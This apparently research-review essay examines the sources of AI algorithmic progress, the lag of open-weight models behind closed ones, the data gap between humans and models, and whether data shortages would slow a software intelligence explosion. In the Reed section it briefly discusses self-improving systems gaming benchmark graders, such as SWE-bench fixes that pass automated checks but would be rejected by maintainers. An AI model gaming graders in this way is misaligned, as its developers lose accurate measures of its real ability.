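The transformer's advantage is partly an improvement in memory. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can go back to any token in its context window. If the estimate is right, a better way of reaching stored information produced most of the efficiency gain in pretraining up to 2023, though nobody has shown how much of the transformer's advantage comes from memory.

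Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 assumes that the pattern holds over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Small errors in a and b grow over that range. Ho's review discussed an earlier version of the work, in which extending the lines to 10^23 operations gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The ranking seems more reliable than the totals, because the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between a and b varied by 25% either way.

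Scale-dependent gains also make the speed of progress hard to define, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at twice the baseline when measured against transformers without that design. A high measured rate of progress can therefore reflect growing compute instead of a steady supply of new ideas.

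### Where the findings conflict

The experiments by Patel and by Gundlach's team disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that most changes to recipes since the transformer bring small gains in small models. Patel's experiments did not measure the two large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified, because his oldest recipe, GPT-2's, was already a transformer, and he gave every combination of recipe and dataset its own best balance between model size and data.

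Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, estimate that better text gives at most a threefold gain, while Patel measured 12-fold. The figures may differ partly because efficiency in predicting text is a different measure from efficiency in answering test questions. The earlier research also found a tenfold gain for its own best dataset, although most older collections were within a factor of three of each other. Settling the matter would require repeating Patel's experiment with at least a thousand times as much compute. If the gain from text shrank and the gain from recipes grew in the larger experiment, small experiments would have exaggerated the importance of data.

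Kaplan's figures seem to conflict more directly with the idea that efficiency gains need ever more compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Yet Kaplan says algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, when Anthropic trained leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The two accounts cover different periods and methods. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and considered only pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities then rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration came in about April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. By one estimate, early reasoning models brought a benefit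 equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, although they also cost more to run.

Such gains are hard to credit to a single input. Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, well-designed tasks and a lot of compute for the model's attempts. If Kaplan uses "algorithmic" in the usual broad sense, his account includes better data and is compatible with Millidge's. Training compute figures can also make a model look more efficient than it is because, as Ho observes, they usually leave out the compute used for any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's Opus models learned partly from the larger Mythos.

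Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence against the view that the size of the final training run has been the binding constraint. It is much weaker evidence against compute in general being the constraint, because Anthropic's total spending on compute grew about fourfold a year over the same period, and its researchers may have needed those chips to find the better methods. An outsider can't separate the two effects. They also matter for self-improvement, though Davidson (2026) expects scale-dependent gains to slow it only slightly, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

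### How quickly open models catch up

If better data explains most of the progress, competitors should be able to copy much of it. A company can keep its code and training text secret, but competitors can still train on its model's output. This method, *distillation*, can take very little compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. On this argument, models with downloadable weights should never be far behind the best closed ones.

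Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months.

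The gap has not steadily narrowed. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Release-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are, because the gap widens until the next open model comes out. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the choice of benchmarks matters too, since each one reflects the concerns of its time.

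A three-month lag would fit with competitors copying data, but it could also arise because good methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. Another possible explanation is the falling amount of compute needed for a given capability. Ho's best guess is that it falls tenfold a year, which is more than 40% in 93 days. At that rate, a company that kept up with the latest methods could match a recent leading model with little more than half the chips.

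The differences between open models are somewhat more informative. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, yet its model is further behind than Moonshot's. This counts against the idea that access to chips alone decides who keeps up. If Moonshot had learned from Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, and Amazon had not, the gap would also fit the copying argument. But the companies differ in many other ways, including how long they have been building leading models and how much effort they put into it.

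In computer security, the best open model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Leading companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves competitors with fewer answers to copy. The longer lag fits the copying argument, but Barry used a different index with a different leading open model, and open developers may have worked less on security.

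Copying also explains how developers catch up better than it explains how the leaders advance. Distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but someone has to reach that level first. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a similar point about algorithms in general, which may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they create new ones. A cleaner test of the copying argument would come if a leading company stopped showing outsiders a particular kind of output. If open models then fell further behind on the skills that this output reveals, but kept pace on other skills, copied data would be a large part of the reason they had stayed so close.

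## Why machines need more data than people, and whether the gap can close

Developers copy one another's outputs and pay experts to write examples because their models need far more data than people do. Researchers call a learner *sample-efficient* if it reaches a given level of skill with little data. A machine as sample-efficient as a person could learn on the job. For example, it could work in a laboratory for a few weeks and learn how slides are prepared there. A shortage of data would then matter much less.

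### The size of the gap

In June 2026, Patel compared how much data people and machines learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is 165,000 times the person's total.

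Other estimates for people are similar or lower. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses an estimate of 100 million words by about age 12, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives 10 million to 100 million by adolescence. The second paper treats all such comparisons as rough, because web pages are unlike speech to children, and children also see, touch and interact with what they are learning about.

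The two totals also buy different things, since a leading model can answer questions on far more subjects than any person. It is more informative to ask how much data each learner needs for the same skill. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did this for early vocabulary. He pictures each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever a child hears it, and the child begins to say the word once the bucket is full. In his model,

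odds of saying a word = constant × age^κ

The odds are the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. If κ (kappa) is 1, every exposure counts equally, and if it is larger, later exposures count for more.

Parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese gave values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. A child with a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months would have a 13% chance at 24 months if κ were 1, but a 70% chance if it were 10.6. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children. The models' κ values clustered around 1, so they did not learn faster as training went on.

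Frank suggests that children learn words faster as they grow partly because their memory and processing mature, and partly because they use the words they know to work out new ones. The reports cover only what children say, so better control of speech could explain some of the acceleration. The models were tiny by current standards. Larger ones can learn a new word from a few examples in the context window, but usually only after training on far more words than a child hears.

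### Whether larger models would close it

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses against Li's estimate of 5.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro. Perhaps machines only need to grow. Patel tests this idea with the Chinchilla law, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, E is the unavoidable error, A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size (N parameters), and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data (D tokens). The researchers fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs.

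Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer gets the lowest error by balancing size and data so that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point the size term is β/α times the data term. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can rise to 1 + β/α times its old value while the total error stays the same. Since the data term shrinks in proportion to D^−β, the developer can cut the data by a factor of

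(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants from data read off a chart in the original paper and found that the published values fitted those data badly. One of the original researchers later explained that the original team's fitting procedure had stopped too early. The table gives the saving under both sets of constants.

| Constants | α | β | Saving in data | What remains of the gap |
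|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5-fold | 5,900 to 59,000 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold | 7,000 to 70,000 times |

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to a model that starts with the best balance of size and data for its compute. Many developers train smaller models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, about ten times the balanced amount. With the newer constants, an infinitely large model could match it using 1/33 of the text, but that would still leave most of the gap between models and people.

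Extrapolation is a more serious problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on balancing model size and data was robust, but this is weak evidence about extremely unbalanced models. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because the formula fitted them badly. Some of these runs had errors up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute, for unknown reasons. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language would have about two tokens per million synapses, far below any ratio in the experiments.

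The formula also leaves out repeated passes over the text and assumes one way of learning. In the experiments on small fixed collections, better training methods have already reduced the data needed severalfold. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more radical method of training enormous models for relatively few steps on a small, varied collection, with unusually large weight changes at each step. Such models might perform poorly until late in training, so researchers could easily give up on them too soon. The proposal is speculative, and testing it properly would take models with trillions of parameters.

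Finally, the law describes how well a model predicts text, not how well it reasons. With the newer constants, an infinitely large model that read 200 million tokens once would be as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among about 42 equally likely ones, compared with 7 for the original Chinchilla model. But even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict text better than people do, and it reasons far worse. A learner may need much less data to reason well than to predict web pages well, and we can't use the law to estimate how much less.

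### What people bring to a new task

Some critics think the comparison is unfair because an adult arrives at a new task with years of experience, whereas a newly created network has none. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this prior knowledge helps. They asked groups of 120 people to finish a platform game without instructions. Players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. Other groups played versions with the same layout and rules but a different appearance.

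| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| The same blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Ladders and platforms that all look different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All these cues removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the hardest version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Many others gave up, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

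The same study also compared people with a reinforcement learning system on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the objects were unrecognisable, while the system needed about 4 million in either case. Hiding the objects' meaning cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The remaining advantage may not come entirely from better learning, because the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

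Evolution might have supplied some of this knowledge, but Patel argues that the genome is far too small to hold a pretrained network. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes, whereas 5 trillion one-byte weights fill 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much. That rules out inheriting knowledge in bulk, but a useful assumption can be short enough to fit. The decoys did more harm than any other single change Dubey and colleagues made, because players could no longer follow the simple rule of investigating whatever stands out. Infants treat objects as connected wholes at two months, long before they can quickly recognise most of them.

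Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning. If so, the genome's size is not evidence against an inherited advantage. It would suggest that people have a better learning procedure, which might be short enough for researchers to discover. The search for one in biology has been disappointing so far. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that the biologically plausible learning rules proposed since 1949 perform no better than the standard training algorithm, and often worse.

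### Whether the senses make up the difference

People also receive much more than words. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, at perhaps 10 bits a second per fibre. In the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, the two eyes send about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, after allowing for the overlap between them. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens, at four bits each, receives 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so by this estimate the child has received 15 times as much data.

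But most of that visual data is repetitive. Someone looking at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. Patel estimates a person's total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, including sensory data. If that total is 10 billion to 100 billion, leading models still train on 100 to 10,000 times as much.

He adds that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they miss a large part of this input. This is good evidence that no single sense supplies the crucial data. It doesn't show that people could manage on words alone, because a blind person still hears and handles objects, and a deaf person still sees. Deaf people who sign may also take in more words than Patel suggests, because sign language is language.

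According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, adding images to the training data has made no major difference to scaling. If a lack of sensory data explained why models need so much text, the images should have sharply reduced that need. Training on robotics data has not helped with other tasks either, whereas robots have gained a lot from models trained on text. The same essay casts doubt on the idea that children learn efficiently because they choose what to study, since they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

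People may also get more from each experience by rehearsing it. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a system does something similar by learning to predict how its surroundings will respond and then practising on those predictions. A 2024 system called EfficientZero V2 trained on about two hours of real-time play in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games but failed badly in some that require long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points and the human scored about 70,000.

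This result weakens the idea that neural networks inevitably need thousands of times more experience than people. But practising on predictions takes extra compute and works only if the predictions are good. An Atari game follows fixed rules, whereas to practise negotiating a contract this way, a system would have to predict how the other side's lawyers would react, which may take a lot of data to learn.

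### The data needed for each new skill

Patel's best argument compares how people and models learn a new skill once both have relevant knowledge. Someone who already knows how to program doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. A pretrained model has been trained on far more code than any programmer has read, yet Patel estimates that AI companies employ at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each skill they add. During reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student tries a textbook problem once or twice.

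Part of the evidence for this comes from job advertisements, which show what companies buy but not the minimum they need. A company that sells a model to millions of users will pay for extra reliability. It can also afford to train inefficiently, because every later session uses the results of the same training. The inefficiency therefore matters most for skills that few customers need or that exist in only one workplace.

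Models look much more efficient when they learn from their context window. A model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool and use it straight away. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives other cases where networks seem to learn from little data about as well as people or animals do, such as learning an unknown language from a book. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline.

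These results show that a heavily trained model can infer a new rule from a few examples but needs far more to build the rule into its weights. Models are therefore fairly close to adults at the first step and far behind at the second. Continual learning methods aim to improve the second step, so if they succeed, they could also greatly reduce the demand for data. Learning from context is limited too, because it depends on abilities gained in earlier training, and a few pages of examples cannot replace years of practice at a difficult job.

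### How much a long attempt can teach

Developers now add many skills through reinforcement learning, which yields very little information for each token the model writes. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, by comparison, every token shows the model what it should have predicted. An untrained model can gain up to about 16 bits from each token, while a well-trained model gains only about 3 because it can already predict most of the text.

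In reinforcement learning on a task with a pass-or-fail grade, the model may write 10,000 to a million tokens before it gets a result. If it passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

bits per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, one bit on average, when the model passes half the time. A model that nearly always fails learns little from another failure.

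| Type of training | Tokens before feedback | Bits of feedback | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at a late stage | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| RL, model passes half the time | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| RL, model passes half the time | 1 million | 1 | 0.000001 |
| RL, model passes 1% of the time | 1 million | 0.08 | 0.00000008 |

These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less. Ord checked the first figure by dividing the size of GPT-4's weights by the number of training tokens, which gave room for about 3 bits per token. But he counted about 30 bits for each parameter, and Morris and colleagues found that a parameter can store only about 3.6. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored roughly 0.36 bits per token, which is still 3,600 times the upper limit for a 10,000-token attempt.

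Reinforcement learning can nevertheless produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, each covering many attempts, as Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He argues that this is because the few bits of information it provides all concern success at the task, while most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to that task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that the reward separates the useful features of an attempt from the noise.

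Some evidence supports Millidge. Developers can train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives it feedback on every token, yet this works less well than reinforcement learning. Counting bits is therefore a poor guide to how fast a model will improve at a particular task, though it is a better guide to how much the model can learn in total. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and that it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Developers often have to train the model on examples of the skill first, which moves much of the need for data to an earlier stage.

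Pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once, so it often improved skills that nobody had targeted. Ord also predicts that reinforcement learning will produce great depth in the chosen tasks but fewer unexpected improvements elsewhere. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle whether he is right, because mathematics is one of the subjects that companies train on most heavily.

A person who fails at a task usually learns more than that they failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives models some of this extra information, such as a program's error message. With the message in its context window, the model can often see what it should have done, and the method trains it to do that without the message. On difficult pass-or-fail questions, this matched the success rate of repeated guessing with a third as many attempts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement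 Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also reports consistent gains from training on written criticism. A threefold saving is small compared with the gap between models and people, but both methods address the step where models are weakest, which is turning what they learn in context into lasting changes in their weights.

### How to tell whether the gap is closing

The yearly BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words, already tracks part of the gap. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The standard rules allow ten passes over the text and any amount of compute, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Each year, the organisers could report how many words the best method needs to reach a fixed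 score. A 50,000-fold gap would close in about 16 years if that number halved every year, or in about five if it fell tenfold every year.

Such contests mainly test grammar and basic knowledge, and their models learn from a mixture of sources that no single child has heard. *Baby Scale* (2026) instead trains models on recordings of individual children's surroundings. Most collections of such recordings lack records of how the children's language developed. With those records, researchers could compare a child with a model that had heard the same words.

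Frank's measure of acceleration would be useful for large models too. A developer could insert invented words into the training text at different stages and count how many mentions the model needed before it used each one correctly. If the count fell steeply during training, the model would be learning to learn, as children do. If it fell only slowly, more training alone would not make the model a better learner.

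The best test of how much data people and models need to learn a work skill would use a skill that is new to both, such as an invented programming language. Experienced programmers and a pretrained model would get the same manual, exercises and corrections, and researchers would count how many exercises each needed. They would test the model once with the material in its context window, and again after training its weights on the material and clearing the window. If the model did well only in the first test, it would have trouble retaining what it learns. If it did badly in both, better memory would not be enough, and companies would have to keep buying examples until they found a better way for models to learn.

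## Whether a shortage of data would stop AI from rapidly improving itself

AI systems that do AI research might themselves find this better way to learn. A shortage of data would then delay rapid self-improvement without preventing it. But the systems might need data from outside the data centre to find that method, or to become good at anything other than AI research. In a May 2026 essay, Tom Reed, formerly of the AI policy institute GovAI, argued that broad superintelligence will require slow and expensive deployment across the economy. A September essay from Forethought argued instead that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

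### Reed's case for practice in the real world

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that superintelligence at everything else would quickly follow. Reed argues that AI systems become good at whatever they can practise. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. He attributes this unevenness to gaps in the training data, and sees no reason why it would end once AI did the research.

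Reed also doubts that skills learned through reinforcement learning (RL) transfer well to other fields. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Companies would have little reason to work this way if training in a few fields improved performance in all the others. Reed admits that RL may generalise better than he thinks, but if it did, he would expect AI companies to have shown it by now.

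Reed argues that for most tasks, AI has no examples to practise on. Programmers leave their actual work online, because code is text, but most other workers leave only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he says, meaning that nobody has published thousands of complete negotiations with investors the way programmers publish code. He compares today's training to teaching AlphaZero, a game-playing program, from chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency doesn't help if there is no data at all, because it only increases what a model learns from each example.

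Simulations can't make up for a shortage of data unless they grade work correctly. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects, human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, so a company could raise its score without producing more usable code. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. An isolated AI system that improved itself against benchmarks might only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

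Some of the missing information doesn't exist anywhere yet. However intelligent an AI is, it can't know how well a new product will sell until customers choose whether to buy it. Reed credits this point to the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. He also doubts that AI researchers could tell a good method of continual learning from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on, so he is not persuaded that they could simply invent an excellent method and let AIs learn everything else once deployed.

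The argument is strongest against the idea that a data centre could master every job in isolation, and weaker as a claim about how well AI could do with little practice. Founders raising their first Series B also lack practice, and those who succeed do so partly by applying general skills to written advice. A lack of market information limits people as much as machines, so an AI system could match a good entrepreneur while still having to launch products to find out what sells.

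Reed concludes that AI will learn most skills by being deployed, or from AI companies recreating parts of the economy, such as factories where workers wear cameras. Both would take time and money. Owners of real-world data would then have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI companies might do best to take over industries one at a time. A commenter on the essay replies that companies will deploy AI in the easier industries anyway, so getting the data may not be much of an obstacle.

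### Forethought's case for a slowdown

Forethought starts from the point when a company's AI systems alone could make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. It expects that by then the AI systems will be faster and far more numerous than the researchers, but will still need much more data to learn anything new. They would have reached this point by learning from an enormous amount of human work, including millions of posts, tutorials and programs about today's methods.

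That material would lose its value as AI systems invented new methods. Today's models learned how transformers work from many explanations and uses of the idea, as well as from the original paper. A successor to the transformer would at first have only a few write-ups, by the AI systems that invented it. The systems might then be as good as people at the old methods but worse at the new ones. Forethought calls this disadvantage a *paradigm tax*. A company could make up for the lack of examples by having AI systems write a large and varied set, or by improving how models learn. It could also avoid the problem by sticking to familiar methods, but that would slow progress too.

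The other problem is a *human-quality ceiling*, roughly the best data that a company can easily get from experts or from things that experts have built. Companies have so far moved towards this ceiling by filtering out poor text and paying for better examples. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Above the ceiling there are no better human examples to copy, so AI systems would have to create their own by thinking for longer, or by setting problems whose answers they could check but not yet find.

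Forethought thinks this is harder but clearly possible, because human experts already build environments in which models surpass them. It adds that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas has not slowed, approaching the ceiling probably has only a small effect.

Forethought is much less worried about the quantity of data. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that AI systems will find ways to get the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips also couldn't train on ever more data, even if the data were available.

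### When progress would still accelerate

Forethought expects the loss of human data to slow each stage of progress by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data made both steps 50% longer, they would take six months and one and a half months. The second step would still be much shorter than the first, so progress would accelerate.

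This conclusion requires the handicap to stay roughly constant. Let T₁ and T₂ be the times that two successive steps would take with plentiful data, and let h₁ and h₂ be the factors by which a shortage lengthens them. The second step is shorter than the first only if

h₂ ÷ h₁ < T₁ ÷ T₂

The right-hand side is 4 in the example, so progress still accelerates if the handicap grows less than fourfold. If the shortage multiplied the length of the second step by 6 instead of 1.5, both steps would take six months and there would be no acceleration. The table adds a third step and assumes that, with plentiful data, each step would take a quarter as long as the one before.

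| Effect of the data shortage | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Handicap starts at 1.5 and doubles each step | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Handicap starts at 1.5 and quadruples each step | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Handicap starts at 1.5 and grows fivefold each step | 6 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

The margin is this large only because the steps in the example shrink so fast. If one step would have taken four months without the handicap and the next three, a handicap that grew by a third between them would be enough to stop the acceleration.

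Forethought also says it would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long. In this example that would be ten months, and the first step takes six, which leaves at most four for the second. The prediction of a mild slowdown therefore already assumes that the handicap does not grow much.

Forethought expects a constant handicap because neither step can draw on better human examples. That shows that the handicap would persist, but not that it would stay the same size. Suppose a model has to think for ten times as long as usual to produce an example slightly better than its normal work. After training on many such examples, it can produce work of that quality at its usual speed. If another tenfold effort then yields the next improvement, the handicap is constant. But if the next improvement took 30 times the usual effort and the one after that 90 times, the effort needed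 to make the data would triple with each step. Progress would then keep accelerating only if each step would otherwise have taken less than a third as long as the one before.

The paradigm tax could also grow for a while. One new method would make some of the human material obsolete, and ten might leave little of it useful. The tax would level off once the material was nearly useless, or sooner if models learned to master an idea from a few papers. Progress could therefore stall early and accelerate later, which still fits Forethought's view that the tax slows the explosion once.

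A reader who commented on the essay raised a more serious possibility. Good researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth running, and they have to keep updating it as their field changes. An AI system that needed thousands of examples to update its judgement might make discoveries faster than it could adjust to them. In that case, progress might not be able to speed up without more chips until AI could learn from about as little data as people do.

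In another model, data makes the acceleration stronger. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches human quality, this has already been slowing progress a little every year. Those slowdowns would end once AI passed human quality, and each later step would be faster than past trends suggest. Forethought thinks a single slowdown at human quality is more likely. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of improving data changes beyond that level, so whether data would strengthen or weaken the acceleration is still a matter of judgement.

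### The returns to research

How fast the steps would shrink without a data problem depends on the *returns parameter*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

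time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, r equals b × c ÷ (1 − a), so r > 1 is the same condition as a + b × c > 1.

Forecasters estimate r from past progress, so their estimates may be too high for research on a fixed stock of chips. Training compute was growing quickly during that progress, and some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose efficiency doubled 12 times while research effort doubled 10 times, giving an r of 1.2. If half of the efficiency doublings came only from applying methods at ever larger scale, the same research on a fixed stock of chips would have produced six doublings, for an r of 0.6.

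| Original r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | After halving r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% shorter | 21% shorter |
| 2 | 29% shorter | equally long |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 59% longer |

Halving r would therefore stop the acceleration if r started at 2 or less. Forethought says only that r might halve, but that a fall that large could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. It classes this as a shortage of compute, because the problem would arise however much data a company had. Davidson expects only a slight slowdown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests a possible way around a compute shortage. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so each round of research could be quicker than the last even on the same chips.

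The value of r also determines how large a data problem would have to be to stop the acceleration. At r = 1.2, each doubling is 11% shorter than the last, so a handicap that grew by 12% with every doubling would cancel the gain. In Forethought's example, each step takes a quarter as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each step would have to contain 12 doublings to achieve this, a roughly 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, while at r = 3 it would need only three doublings. Forethought's argument is therefore fairly safe if returns to research are high, but if r is only slightly above 1, even a small upward trend in the difficulty of making data could stop the acceleration.

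### Whether a learning method transfers

Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to produce both a superhuman AI researcher and a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, which companies could then use for other jobs. But the explosion might produce only the researcher. Forethought suggests several ways to develop such a learning method, including new training algorithms and synthetic practice. Models might also learn over long periods within the context window, though Forethought thinks they would then need to store their thoughts as lists of numbers rather than words.

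Reed's doubts about generalisation mostly concern trained networks, where the two sides agree. A network trained on chess, for example, can't play Go. But AlphaZero's training method worked for both games, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, yet people can use it to learn string theory. From these examples, Forethought infers that a method developed inside a data centre would very probably work outside it.

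These examples show that a learning method can work in a new field, but most of them do not show that it needs little data there. AlphaZero practised on millions of games against itself, which was possible because a computer can apply the rules of chess and Go exactly, but nobody has comparable rules for running a hospital ward. Transformers can label images, but only after training on a very large number of them. The examples were also selected because they succeeded, so they leave out methods that worked in one field and worked poorly in another.

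Self-driving cars are a less encouraging precedent. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the technology followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades because safety and practical problems limited how fast each version could learn. A teenager, by contrast, needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. The comparison supports both sides because efficient learning is possible, but engineers have not found a way to reproduce it.

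People are the best evidence for Forethought's claim, because their learning is both general and efficient. Evolution did not select people for office work, whereas an AI company could test directly whether learning transfers to new tasks. Forethought proposes developing a learning method on mathematics and programming, then trying it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government IT systems. Researchers would keep revising the method until it transferred well, and would also check it on a few physical tasks.

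This procedure partly answers Reed's question about how an isolated laboratory could compare learning methods. The held-back tasks would serve as the varied set of problems. But most digital tasks let a learner start again after a mistake and give a clear result within hours. A method might depend on those conditions without anyone noticing, then fail at a job where a bad decision does damage two years later. Adding a few real workplaces to the test set would reveal much more than adding another hundred pieces of software.

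### Collecting data from workplaces

Even an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would need to see how each job works. Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience per job in four months. A skill specific to a single role would take longer to learn, because the AI system would have to shadow the one person in that role.

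Money is not an obvious obstacle. Four months of full-time work is about 700 hours, which would cost about $100,000 a person at the bankers' rate of $150 an hour. Recording 1,000 people in one job would therefore cost about $100 million. Doing the same for 1,000 jobs would cost about $100 billion, ten times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The cost could be far lower, because most workers earn much less than former bankers and their employers already pay them.

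The limited content of the recordings is a bigger problem. In 300 years of combined experience, an event that each worker meets once a decade would occur only about 30 times. No recording would follow a decision for more than four months, so the data could not show whether an engineer's design held up or an investment paid off. Company archives could supply some of those outcomes.

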